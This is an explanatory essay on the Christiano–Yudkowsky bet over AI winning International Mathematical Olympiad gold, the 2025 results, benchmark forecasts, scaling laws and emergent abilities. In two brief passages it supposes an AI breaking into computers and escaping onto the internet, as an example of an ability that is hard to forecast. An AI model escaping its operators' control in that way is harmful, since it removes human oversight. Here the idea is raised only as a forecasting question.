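Traders were much less sure of gold just before the 2025 contest than they had been a few months earlier. The price on Manifold had risen to about 69% after the silver medal and to 85% early in 2025. In March, an evaluation found that the leading language models scored below 5% on the United States olympiad, which helps select the American team for the IMO. By 12 July the price had fallen to 45%. But Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, gave AlphaProof a 70% chance of gold in *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*. Nearly all of that chance came from the possibility that the contest would have few hard combinatorics problems.

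The contest took place on 15 and 16 July. That weekend, OpenAI announced that an experimental language model had scored 35, solving problems 1 to 5 and producing no solution to problem 6. The LessWrong discussion *OpenAI Claims IMO Gold Medal* reproduces the announcement. The model worked under the contestants' time limits, without tools or internet access, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Three former IMO medallists marked each proof independently, and OpenAI finalized each score only when all three agreed.

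Google DeepMind announced the following Monday that its system had solved the same five problems and earned the same score. The system was an advanced version of Gemini Deep Think, a language model that explores several lines of reasoning at once. It too read the official problem statements and finished within 4.5 hours. IMO coordinators marked its work, and the IMO's president, Gregor Dolinar, confirmed the 35 points. The cutoff for gold was 35, which 67 of the 630 human contestants reached.

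The mathematician Terence Tao warned against comparing such AI results too simply with the contestants' results. He said a human team that might not reliably win bronze under normal conditions could win gold if its leader gave it more time, rewrote the problems, offered hints or submitted only the best of six answers. The AI teams had also chosen their own test conditions. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quoted Tao in *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025), thought these objections mattered mainly for comparing one AI with another.

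These caveats matter little for the bet. Only OpenAI has vouched for its test conditions, but Google's result would have been enough on its own. Google had given its model a collection of good solutions to earlier problems and some general hints about IMO questions. Christiano's terms did not forbid either, and human contestants prepare with far more material. The terms also allowed picking the best of several candidate proofs, provided the system picked it.

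The Manifold price rose to 93% after OpenAI's announcement, and the market later resolved YES. According to a comment under *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano confirmed the result, which was sufficient under the market's rules.

### The hardest problem

Christiano's second prediction, a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, turned out better. He wanted to leave out problems that are hard for people but routine for machines, such as most geometry problems, which a program can turn into systems of equations and solve by calculation. He would have preferred to read each paper and pick the hardest problem by hand, but he committed to a rule to avoid arguments. The hardest problem was number 6, unless number 6 was geometry, or number 6 was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics. In either case, it was number 3.

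| Contest | Problem 3 | Problem 6 | "Hardest" by the rule | Solved by an AI at the contest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | combinatorics | algebra | 3 | no |
| 2025 | number theory | combinatorics | 6 | no |

The exception for algebra applied in 2024, when AlphaProof solved problem 6, a functional equation that only five contestants had solved completely. Without the exception, it would have counted as the hardest problem. Even then, Christiano probably wouldn't have lost on his 4% prediction, because it had the same time limits as the one on gold and AlphaProof had needed up to three days for some problems. He had written down the exception more than two years earlier, because he expected some algebra to be easy for machines and improvised combinatorial arguments to be very hard.

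Readers had argued in 2022 over whether his two percentages were consistent. One thought an AI might solve the hardest problem before it won gold, citing problem 3 from 2005, an inequality that a program with the right tool could prove in one line. Christiano agreed that this was a weakness. He estimated that there might be a 10% chance of such an inequality appearing in the hardest slot at one of the four contests, and a 50% chance that a serious effort would solve it, so this possibility alone came to more than 4%.

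Another reader, who had sat on the jury of a similar competition, thought an AI was far more likely to win gold than to solve the hardest problem. His example was the 2015 Olympiad, where the five easiest problems were two in geometry, an easy one in combinatorics, an equation in whole numbers and a functional equation. He wrote that a specialised program might score 35 points on them without being remotely able to solve problem 6, which was in combinatorics. At the 2025 Olympiad, two AIs scored 35 points and missed problem 6, which was again in combinatorics. They were general language models, though, rather than the collection of special-purpose solvers he had in mind.

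### Scoring the bet

Yudkowsky had given gold twice the probability that Christiano did, so it earned him

log₂(16 ÷ 8) = 1 bit.

If no AI had won gold, Christiano would have earned credit for giving that outcome 92% against Yudkowsky's 84%:

log₂(92 ÷ 84) ≈ 0.13 bits.

The stakes were lopsided because both men thought gold was unlikely. Christiano would have needed nearly eight such wins to make up for one loss. The odds were still fair, because each man could expect to gain by his own probabilities. Yudkowsky's expected gain was 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano's was about 0.04. Neither had reason to think the bet would settle much of their disagreement.

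Christiano at first wrote that if Yudkowsky won the bet, a listener who had trusted the two equally should give him twice the weight. A reader objected that this was far too strong, because neither man had put much work into the question, and suggested raising Yudkowsky's weight by 5% instead. Christiano largely agreed and moved the remark to a footnote. The bet compared forecasts that each man had thought about for only a few hours, so it was a poor test of their theories of AI.

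Yudkowsky's and Christiano's forecasts can be compared with those from a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, in which specialists and superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) estimated the risks and progress of AI and other technologies. The Institute later reported that the superforecasters had given IMO gold by 2025 a 2.3% chance and the AI specialists 8.6%. Scored in the same way as the bet, the reader who gave 30% did better than all of them. Yudkowsky beat the superforecasters by 2.8 bits and the specialists by 0.9. Christiano beat the superforecasters by 1.8 bits, a larger margin than his loss to Yudkowsky.

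### What Christiano said he would change

Christiano also said in advance how gold would change his other forecasts. He would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%, and his probability of a hard takeoff, which corresponds to fast takeoff here, from 30% to about 50%. He explained the second change by saying that gold would suggest engineering effort and social circumstances were holding AI back, rather than the slow, smooth growth of machine learning.

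These numbers imply that he thought gold was a little more than twice as likely if takeoff was going to be fast. If gold had an 8% chance and would leave the two kinds of takeoff equally likely, then gold with a fast takeoff had a 4% chance, as did gold without one. Since he gave a fast takeoff a 30% chance, gold had about a 13% chance (4/30) if takeoff was going to be fast and about a 6% chance (4/70) otherwise. The absence of gold would have lowered his probability of a fast takeoff only from 30% to 28%.

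He promised a somewhat smaller change if an AI won gold in only some of the four years and never solved the hardest problem. That is what happened, so the 40% and 50% overstate what he committed to.

### A wrong date or a jump?

The bet clearly showed that Christiano and most forecasters had expected gold too late. It is harder to learn from it whether progress is steady or sudden. Christiano had warned of this before the result, saying that theorem proving had almost no trend to extrapolate, little investment and low economic importance. His theory predicts steady progress where many people are competing for something valuable, which was not the case for theorem proving in 2022.

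This defence fits the silver medal better than the gold. AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 were specialised systems, and plausibly a well-equipped team had turned to a neglected problem, as DeepMind had done with Go. The 2025 gold medal winners were language models, the most heavily funded kind of AI. OpenAI's researchers said that they had done very little work specifically for the IMO and that the result came from general training methods and from letting the model think for hours. Kosoy's complaint that nobody knows where a field ends applies here. If the relevant field is language models as a whole, it was crowded, and Christiano cannot explain the surprise by pointing to low investment in theorem proving.

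The details of OpenAI's project also favour Yudkowsky. Noam Brown, one of the three researchers behind the model, said that it came from a small effort based on his colleague Alexander Wei's idea, which few people believed in, and that the result surprised many at OpenAI. This is close to the kind of secret that Yudkowsky said Christiano's view did not allow for. Progress was also quick. Sheryl Hsu, the third member of the team, noted that about fifteen months earlier OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored only 12% on the AIME, an American school competition with much easier problems.

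But the secret gave nobody a lead, because Google DeepMind reached the same score at the same contest, by what Brown called a somewhat different approach. One would expect such a tie in a crowded field, and it is hard to reconcile with a single group finding a missing piece that nobody else has. A slightly worse system had also come a year before, as Christiano's argument requires, and had scored 28 points. It was slower and more specialised, and it needed human translators, so the seven-point gain does not capture the whole improvement. Even so, anyone who had followed the 2024 contest had a year's warning that gold might be close.

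The choice of problems happened to make AI's improvement look larger than it was. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the five solved problems were no harder than ones AI could already solve, while the sixth was much harder than anything an AI had solved. More than 15% of contestants solved problem 3, the highest share for a problem 3 in a decade, and Google's publicly available Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes solved it too. On a more typical exam, the same models might have solved four problems and won silver, and Christiano would have won the bet. An unusually easy sixth problem could instead have made him lose on both predictions.

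The forecast dates also moved gradually, but not evenly. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* quotes figures that put the median predicted year for IMO gold at 2043 in July 2021, 2029 a year later, 2028 in 2023 and 2026 in 2024. The first forecast was 18 years too late, and the median moved 14 years closer to the actual date in the first twelve months, before any AI had come near a medal. During that time, language models improved much faster than forecasters had predicted on MATH, a standard set of competition problems. Forecasts can jump because people look properly at a question for the first time, as Christiano's did when he moved from 4% to 8%, so this series is poor evidence of a jump in AI capabilities.

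Yudkowsky's 2021 scenario came close to what happened. He had imagined startling headlines followed by gold a year later, and each came one year after the date he had suggested. But he had said only that this would not surprise him, and he gave gold by 2025 only about one chance in six. Christiano never said that smooth progress ruled out such a sequence. He said the question tested other parts of his thinking, because no trend line could be extended that far.

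The choice of subject also worked against Christiano. He had let Yudkowsky look for topics on which they disagreed, and such a search tends to find topics the other person has thought about least carefully. Christiano made this point before the 2025 contest, and added that people often overestimate the difficulty of tasks in their own specialty. He did not attribute all of his error to these causes. Public progress in AI mathematics over the previous four years had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected, meaning he had thought there was only about a 10% chance of faster progress.

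That admission matters more to the wider debate than the medal does. Christiano had claimed that his picture of the near future was clear enough that IMO gold should surprise him, and he had agreed beforehand that a gold would be evidence that his error bars were too narrow in general. Yudkowsky had the advantage in the bet because his error bars were wider. But one event to which Christiano had given 8% is weak evidence that he was poorly calibrated, since about one in twelve such events happens even for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. The two men would have needed a larger set of bets to tell whether he was a bad forecaster or just unlucky, and they never managed to put one together.

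## Other bets and forecasts put on record in 2021 and 2022

While Yudkowsky and Christiano were looking for bets, other people put larger sets of forecasts on record. Some gave a probability for every possible test score, some staked money, and one reader of the debate posted a list of predictions. Most of those who got a date wrong had expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. This does not by itself support Yudkowsky's view, since progress can be much faster than people expect and still be smooth.

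### Competition problems and exam questions

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of the best score any AI would reach on four tests by 30 June of each year from 2022 to 2025. Two of the tests suit language models. MATH consists of competition problems for which the AI must produce the answer itself, and MMLU of multiple-choice exam questions from high-school to professional level. In the third test, the AI must recognise actions in short videos, and in the fourth it must classify small pictures altered to fool it.

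Between 60 and 70 people took part through Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. They gave full probability distributions, so Steinhardt could check their confidence as well as their best guesses.

| Test | Forecast for June 2022 | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Video recognition | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Altered pictures | 70.4% | 66.6% |

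The MATH and MMLU results both fell outside the forecasters' 90% confidence intervals. The forecasters were too optimistic about results on altered pictures, so they weren't underestimating AI progress in every area.

The best score on the MATH test in August 2021 was 6.9%. The forecasters expected about 13% in 2022, 21% in 2023, 31% in 2024 and 52% in 2025. Steinhardt found the 2025 figure startling, and at least one person had told his group that the test was pointless because it was so far beyond what AI could do. On the day the first forecasts came due, Google announced that Minerva, a language model with extra training on mathematical text, had scored 50.3%.

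Steinhardt considered whether the forecasters had done a poor job, because the prizes came to about $20 per person per question and Hypermind's website limited how wide a distribution people could enter. But he had also paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong record, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without any such limit. Google's 2022 score was at about the 75th percentile of Samotsvety's forecast, so the group had given only about a 25% chance of a higher score in 2026. Steinhardt concluded that the progress really was surprising.

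A reader of his results suggested a reason to have expected a wider range. Low scores on a new test may show only that few people have worked on it. Researchers had tried only a couple of models on MATH and had not yet prompted them to write out their reasoning. On Lambada, a language test, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of publication.

### Too late, with or without a jump

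The MATH scores illustrate how a forecast can be badly wrong about dates even if progress is steady. The record rose from 6.9% in August 2021 to 69.6% by June 2023. Had it risen in a straight line, by about 2.8 points a month, it would have passed 52% around the end of 2022, two and a half years before the forecasters expected.

Actual progress was less even, because Minerva alone raised the top MATH score from about 7% to 50%. That was nearly four years of progress at the rate the forecasters expected. The usual test of a discontinuity is how many years of earlier progress it represents, but this is harder to estimate because MATH was only a few months old when they made their forecasts. The yearly figures also depend heavily on announcement dates. If Google had announced Minerva a day later, the June 2022 score would have been much lower and the June 2023 score would have been the same.

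The second year is easier to interpret. Steinhardt (2023), in *AI forecasting two years in*, attributed the new MATH record to several separate improvements, adding up to about 18 percentage points:

| Source of the gain | Estimated points |
|---|---|
| Training the model on its own correct, step-by-step solutions | +8 |
| A larger model | +5 |
| A better balance between model size and training data | +4 |
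| More training data | +2 |
| Less specifically mathematical training | −1 |

The biggest gain was apparently an accident, since the researchers had added that step only to put the model's reasoning in a convenient format. A year earlier, Steinhardt had listed most of these sources and could easily imagine a total gain of 14 points. This resembles Christiano's picture of progress in a crowded field. But the individual figures are one man's estimates, made afterward, and no experiment measured them separately.

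Forecasters also did better the second time. In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own probability distributions for June 2023. The MATH result fell at his 41st percentile and the MMLU result, 86.4% by OpenAI's GPT-4, at his 66th. He judged that Metaculus forecasters had done slightly better than he had. Their median for MMLU was 83%, according to a comment under *Forecasting ML benchmarks in 2023*. Hypermind's forecasters were again far too low on MMLU, with a median of 72.5% when Steinhardt published his forecasts. He pointed out at the time that just combining two published methods should give about 74%.

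Superforecasters also did badly in the first round of the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament. They gave only a 5% chance that the MATH score would exceed 55% in 2024, and the record passed that level a year early. According to Steinhardt, they had not taken Minerva into account, but the AI specialists may have heard about it in time.

More recent forecasts have been closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews an AI Digest survey in which the median forecasts were close on most benchmarks and too low on one. This improvement is mild evidence for smooth progress, because practice and fresh data should help forecasters less if scores jump unpredictably. Scores also become easier to predict as they approach 100%, which happened quickly on MATH. OpenAI's o1 scored about 95% on it in September 2024, nine months before the date for which Hypermind's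 forecasters had predicted 52%.

### An offer to people with short timelines

In April 2022, when the MATH record was still about 7%, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu offered to bet against people who expected powerful AI soon. They listed several events and offered even odds that no more than one would happen by 1 January 2026. *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, a prediction-market page, quotes three of them:

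- An AI scores above 80% on every task in MMLU.
- An AI scores above 90% on MATH without a calculator.
- A laboratory trains a single model, other than one for self-driving, with more than 10³⁰ arithmetic operations or with hardware that would cost $1 billion from competitive cloud providers.

The first condition is stricter than it looks, because a model can average 86.4% over 57 subjects, as GPT-4 did, and still score below 80% in several of them. The third condition can be met in two very different ways, since a laboratory could spend $1 billion on a training run long before it could pay for 10³⁰ operations.

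Two people accepted versions of the offer. Barnett conceded to both in March 2023, nearly three years before the deadline and in the same month OpenAI released GPT-4. He had not yet lost, but he thought he very probably would, and that if he won, it would be on a technicality.

Barnett and Besiroglu had designed the bet to test timelines, and it did that well. The concession is not evidence for a sudden takeoff, because an AI could have met the second condition by gaining two points a month on MATH or eighty-five in one afternoon. To test whether progress was gradual or sudden, they would have needed to bet on the scores in between, as Steinhardt's forecasters did.

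### Five hundred dollars on Olympiad gold

After GPT-4 appeared, a man named Kelvin arranged a bet on Twitter with Michael Vassar, a former president of MIRI's predecessor organisation. He described it in *I bet $500 on AI winning the IMO gold medal by 2026*. The terms were similar to those of a Metaculus question but did not require the AI to be open source. Zvi Mowshowitz agreed to settle any dispute. On those terms, Kelvin won the bet when AI systems earned gold medals in July 2025, about five months before the deadline.

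Kelvin said in advance that if he lost, he would conclude that search, the systematic exploration of possible next steps, was much harder in mathematics than in games like Go. He would also conclude that superintelligence was further away and that the field lacked good search algorithms more than it lacked computing power. He complained that existing systems wrote out one attempt from start to finish and threw it away if it failed. Like Yudkowsky, he expected large gains from better search.

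The result only partly supports that theory. Google's winning model used a kind of search, but OpenAI's researchers credited more general methods. Kelvin was right about the date, but the event doesn't show how much of the improvement came from a new method and how much from doing more of what already worked.

The bettors' friends and critics also disagreed about what it would mean for an AI to win gold. Kelvin thought that once AI could beat humans at mathematics, humans would no longer be better at anything fundamental. Other readers expected mathematics to be unusually easy to automate, because a computer can check proofs and a system can learn from its own attempts. One compared the AI that would win gold to AlphaGo Zero, which excelled at Go but could do nothing else.

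Christiano took a position between these. He thought Olympiad problems were easier than real research but not very far from it. The main difference, in his view, was that the hardest research problems take people 100 to 1,000 times as long. He would have been surprised if a thousand to ten thousand times more computing power, together with suitable training data, could not close the gap between Olympiad gold and AI that transforms research. Companies can increase both computing power and data gradually. He also said that gold in 2023 would make him expect transformative AI well before 2030.

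### One reader's list for 2026

In the comments under the transcript of the September 2021 conversation, a reader asked both camps for predictions that could be checked by about 2026. One person who leaned towards Christiano's view replied with seven. He called them conservative and said he would be very disappointed if fewer than five came true. Another reader offered to bet against four of them, on programming, household robots, self-driving and chatbots, and pressed him to make the vague ones more precise.

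| Prediction, in its more precise form | Position in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does at least half the programming work that people would have done in 2019 | Undecided, because nobody measures this across the economy |
| Companies sell humanoid household robots, though few people own one | Met: the company 1X began taking orders in October 2025 |
| Between 10 and 70% of American car trips are autonomous or in self-driving mode | Missed |
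| AI beats top players at nearly every game, and learns most games from the screen in under a day on one graphics processor | Not met, on public evidence |
| Chatbots regularly pass Turing tests and have lasting memory and personalities | Largely met for short, casual tests |
| A reputable institution claims AI has added at least 0.5% to American or world output, while world growth stays near its trend | Met |
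| At least two job titles have lost half their workers since 2019 | Undecided |

He reaches his target only if both undecided items are resolved in his favor. The economic claim was far too easy to meet. The second reader found that the accounting firm PwC had reportedly credited AI with $2 trillion of world output in 2018, three years before the prediction. That was more than 2% of the total and over four times the threshold.

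The chatbot item concerns the Turing test, in which a judge talks to a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The second reader expected AI to pass weak versions by 2026 but not a strong one with determined expert judges. The first reader then specified that chatbots would fool competent judges for at least thirty minutes. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, reported that judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human in 73% of their tests, but these conversations lasted only five minutes.

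The same item contains the list's biggest underestimate. The author expected the public chatbots of 2026 to be about as competent as GPT-3, with better memory and steadier personalities. He was roughly right about the social use of chatbots but missed most of the improvement in the models.

He made the opposite mistake on self-driving. He believed that Tesla and Waymo already had good enough technology in 2021 and lacked only institutional acceptance. He later offered an easier version, in which more than 10% of cars on the road could drive themselves or needed a human to take over less than once in a typical trip. In the United States that would be nearly 30 million cars, about three times as many as Tesla has ever built worldwide. Even a perfect software update could not have met that target by 2026, because people replace their cars slowly.

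Software that companies can deliver over the internet improved faster than the author expected, while technology that requires new vehicles on roads came later. These errors in dates provide little evidence about takeoff because Christiano and Yudkowsky could each explain the pattern.

### A history written in advance

In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, published *What 2026 looks like*. He wrote a history of 2022, assumed it had all happened, wrote 2023 on that basis, and continued year by year to 2026. He used this method to avoid choosing an ending first and then arranging events to reach it. Clara Collier interviewed him about the results in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026* (2026) and called his predictions "frighteningly accurate".

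He put the cost of training the biggest models of 2023 at hundreds of millions of dollars, which was about right, since OpenAI's chief executive said that GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. Some of his dates were well off. He expected AI to match human experts at Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal, in 2025, but Meta's program Cicero ranked in the top tenth of players in an online league in November 2022. He also expected the age of the AI assistant to begin in 2026, but hundreds of millions of people were already using ChatGPT by then. That date looks better if an assistant means a system that carries out long tasks by itself.

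Even this admired forecast was about three years too late on Diplomacy. It was better on the general course of events, with large language models at the centre and commercial products growing out of them. Kokotajlo gave no probabilities for individual events, so nobody can score the scenario as they can Steinhardt's forecasters, and readers may remember its hits better than its misses.

The scenario also shows why a good near-term record cannot settle the debate. Kokotajlo described five years of fairly steady progress, yet he leaned towards Yudkowsky on takeoff and said writing such scenarios had pushed him further that way. In a comment on the 2021 debate, he explained how timelines affected his view. If human-level AI arrived in 2030, Christiano's theory implied that world output would double between 2025 and 2028 and again in 2029, and that growth should already have been speeding up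 when Kokotajlo wrote. He saw no sign of that. Christiano and Ajeya Cotra mostly concluded that human-level AI would take more than ten years, while he mostly concluded that takeoff would be fast.

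## From GPT-3 to GPT-4: smooth training curves and abilities nobody had dated

The Olympiad bet and the MATH forecasts were about particular tests. In the November 2021 comments, the participants also argued about a more general question, whether anyone could have predicted GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Gwern's essay *Scaling Hypothesis* describes what was new about GPT-3. It had 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), 117 times as many as its predecessor GPT-2, and it could take on new tasks from instructions or a few examples in the prompt.

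### Loss and scaling laws

A language model learns by guessing the next token, which is a word or part of a word, in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it guesses, and is higher when the model gave less probability to the token that came next. Perplexity expresses the loss as a number of equally likely options. On Lambada, a test in which the model must supply the last word of a passage, GPT-2 had a perplexity of 8.6 and GPT-3 had one of 3.0. This means GPT-2 was about as unsure as if it were choosing among nine such options, and GPT-3 among three.

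Loss falls very regularly as developers use more computing power. The usual formula, or scaling law, is

L(C) = aC^b + c,

where *C* is the computing power used in training and the other letters are constants fitted to earlier models. Because *b* is negative, the first term shrinks as *C* grows. If ten times the computing power cuts that term by 20%, then 10,000 times the computing power cuts it by 59%. The constant *c* is a floor. *larger language models may disappoint you*, an essay on the case for scaling up GPT, explains it as the noise that remains in text after a model has found every pattern. The essay adds that models might get stuck above this floor if the last patterns are too hard for them.

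### The argument over GPT-3

Matthew Barnett posted a chart of perplexity on Penn Treebank, a standard collection of text. GPT-3 was only one or two years ahead of the trend, so he thought the result had been fairly predictable.

Gwern called this "a precise answer to the wrong question". He preferred to measure loss in bits per character, where one bit is the uncertainty of a coin toss. He said no one could tell from the numbers alone that a model with a loss of 0.80 would be useful, one at 0.90 largely useless and one at 0.95 a toy. He listed questions that no one could answer from the chart: at what loss a model could break into computers and escape onto the internet, how large a model must be before it can learn a task from a few examples, and how much money the next small improvement would be worth.

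Small differences in loss add up. Over a passage of a hundred characters, a difference of 0.15 bits per character comes to 15 bits, so a model with a loss of 0.80 gives the correct passage about 33,000 times the probability that a model with a loss of 0.95 does. This helps explain how a gradual fall in loss can produce a large change in behaviour, but it doesn't let us predict what the change will be or when it will happen.

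Yudkowsky sided with Gwern. He suspected the gradualists of a shell game, in which they point to a smooth line that nobody cares about and then promise equally smooth progress in the abilities that matter. He expected such lines to stay smooth even as the world ended. He thought someone who had watched AI develop on several other planets could mark in advance where on the curve the dangerous abilities would appear, but nobody had that experience.

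Christiano replied that he was happy to forecast benchmark scores, revenue and the jobs AI would do. He said researchers usually extrapolate the tasks they care about, and the sudden spikes Gwern had mentioned seemed to him basically measurement artefacts. Barnett cited a Google study of chatbots in which human ratings of how sensible and specific the answers were rose almost linearly as perplexity fell. He admitted that arithmetic might be an exception but expected such exceptions to be rare.

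Both sides agreed that GPT-3 had stayed close to its curve. Gwern found this shocking because most experts had expected the curve to flatten. Barnett considered a continuing trend a success for people who extrapolate trends. Yudkowsky objected that it is easy to be unsurprised afterwards. He credited Dario Amodei, a former head of research at OpenAI who later co-founded Anthropic, with predicting GPT-2 and GPT-3.

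One reader combined the two pictures by pointing out that many abilities follow an S-shaped curve as models grow, while developers increase model size in big steps. A single new model can therefore land halfway up the curve, as GPT-3 did in arithmetic, even though intermediate models would have shown steady improvement. Another reader compared loss to the density of transistors on a chip. People could infer from the trend in density that more surprises were coming, but not when the iPhone would arrive.

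Gwern challenged Barnett to describe the best AI of November 2023. Barnett considered predicting a model's particular abilities a much more specific task than predicting its measured performance. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, eight months before Gwern's date.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two forecasts, one of which was the model's final loss on some of the company's own code that it had kept out of the training data. OpenAI made this prediction shortly after the training run began. It fitted a scaling law to models trained with at most about a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power and did not use partial results from the run itself. The prediction was highly accurate.

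The second forecast was about coding ability, measured by HumanEval, a set of problems that require a model to write short Python functions. OpenAI left out the fifteen hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. Before training finished, it recorded a prediction of GPT-4's pass rate in each group, based on models with no more than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. The company shows the result for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. The other forecasts were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

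Christiano had sketched nearly the same method in September 2021, when Ajeya Cotra suggested betting on MATH. He said he would look at how fast scores rose with model size and measure problems of different difficulty separately, because scores on hard problems stay flat for a while before they climb.

In OpenAI's formula, the logarithm of the pass rate shrinks towards zero as a power law in compute. Suppose a hundredfold increase in compute raises the pass rate from 0.01% to 1%. Each further hundredfold increase then changes the pass rate to its square root, giving 10%, 32% and 56%. A tester who tried each model once on each of fifty problems would probably see no successes with the first two models and about five with the third. With tens of thousands of attempts per problem, the tester would see the improvement from the start.

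The method therefore depends on small models succeeding occasionally. OpenAI could not estimate the lowest pass rates, so it fit only problems that every model solved at least once in many attempts. This excludes the abilities Gwern was asking about, which small models don't show at all. The forecast also compares models trained by the same methods, so it shows that OpenAI could scale up one recipe predictably but gives little evidence of how much better the 2023 recipe was than the one used for GPT-3. Only OpenAI had the smaller models, so nobody outside the company could have made the forecast.

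Some trends even reversed. The Inverse Scaling Prize was a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse. In one of these tasks, Hindsight Neglect, the model must judge whether a bet was worth taking given the odds, when the outcome went against them. Earlier models got worse at this as they grew, but GPT-4 did well. OpenAI cited this as an example of a capability that remained hard to predict.

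The company also gave GPT-4 many exams written for people, without training it specifically for them. It published no forecasts of its scores, and the gains over GPT-3.5, the previous model, varied widely from exam to exam.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (American lawyers) | 213 of 400 | 298 of 400 |
| AP Calculus BC (school mathematics) | 1 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| GRE Writing (graduate admission) | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
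| AP English Literature | 2 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 36 of 150 | 30 of 150 |

OpenAI's estimate that GPT-4 had raised the model's bar exam result from roughly the 10th percentile of human candidates to the 90th made headlines. The gain was 21% of the maximum score. Human candidates' scores are close together, so this moderate gain was enough to put the model ahead of most candidates. Even so, nobody could have predicted from a falling loss curve that results would improve so much in law and not at all in literature.

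### Are the jumps real?

Jason Wei and colleagues had meanwhile given these sudden jumps a name in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In one of the dozens of examples they collected, GPT-3's arithmetic score was close to zero in the smaller versions and rose sharply at about 13 billion parameters.

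In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that most of these jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Over 92% of the claimed examples on BIG-bench, a large collection of tasks contributed by many researchers, used one of two measures that give no credit for a nearly correct answer. When they rescored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the jump became a gradual improvement. With more test problems, they also found that the small models did better than chance. They even made abilities seem to emerge suddenly in image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough measure.

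Suppose a problem takes ten steps, the model has the same chance of getting each one right, and a single mistake spoils the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then the chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each step right | Average number of correct steps | Chance that the whole answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 11% |
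| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |

A test that counts correct steps shows steady progress from 5 to 8 to 9.5, but if only the final answer is marked, the models go from never solving the problem to solving it occasionally, and then usually.

This is what Christiano had in mind when he called the spikes artefacts, two years before Schaeffer and his co-authors published their evidence. One reader in 2021 reported that early BIG-bench results rose faster once models passed ten billion parameters, with some tasks going from almost zero to nearly human level. Another replied that this could be a selection effect, because people designing a new test would naturally choose tasks that existing small models failed. If most tasks follow an S-shaped curve, a collection chosen that way will seem to accelerate just as larger models appear. The second reader was not sure he would have predicted this in advance, and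 he thought some of the acceleration might be real.

### When nearly right is useless

Harsh measures, which give no credit for nearly correct work, are often the ones that matter. A program with one wrong line may not run, for example. Yudkowsky had made this point about GPT-3, which he thought had few applications because it was not quite right and not quite complete. He compared it to a self-driving car that handles 99% of road situations but has almost no economic value. Christiano thought GPT-3's main problem was that it was still very dumb.

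The threshold is sharper for longer tasks. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time finishes 0.6% of 100-step jobs without a mistake. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. A small improvement on a test of single steps can therefore make a model reliable enough for people to give it the whole job.

An ability can therefore have sudden effects and still be predictable. Someone who knows the ten steps and the chance of success at each can calculate when the whole answer will start to come out right. Real steps are not independent, and a model that checks its work can recover from mistakes, but a forecaster can measure both effects. Prediction is hardest for the tasks Gwern asked about. Nobody had a list of the steps an AI would need to escape onto the internet, and there might be many ways to do it.

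People can also make the threshold less sharp by correcting a model's mistakes. A programmer who fixes two mistakes in a ten-step draft gets some value from a model that almost never succeeds alone. Christiano's economic forecasts relied on this partial usefulness. Yudkowsky worried mostly about systems that act without anyone to correct them, and for those the final column of the table is the relevant one.

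### Forecasting tasks from smaller models

Later researchers tried to turn this reasoning into a forecasting method. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) treats every token of an answer as a step. The chance of a correct answer is then the product of the chances for its tokens. If the loss on each token falls as the same power of model size *N*, the losses add up, and the chance of success is roughly

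exp(−cN^−α),

where *c* and α are positive constants. This has the same form as OpenAI's formula for HumanEval, with model size in place of computing power. It requires every token to improve at the same rate and the loss on each to approach zero in the end. Neither is likely to be exactly true, since in most answers a few tokens carry the difficult decision and the rest are routine.

Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast for a different reason. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) traces the difficulty to the wrong options. A model's probability for the correct answer might rise from 10% to 20% while its probability for one wrong answer rises from 8% to 25%, which changes its choice from right to wrong. Forecasting the score therefore requires predicting the probabilities of the wrong options too, and the loss on the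 correct text does not measure those.

By 2025, research had moved on to more realistic tests. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) looks for scaling laws on tests where the model writes its own answer instead of choosing one. *Predicting Task Performance with Context-aware Scaling Laws* (2025) accounts for the context, meaning the text the model is given when it answers. Researchers were still looking for such laws two years after GPT-4, which supports Gwern's complaint that the link between loss and abilities was missing in 2021. It also supports Barnett's reply that researchers were actively trying to find it.

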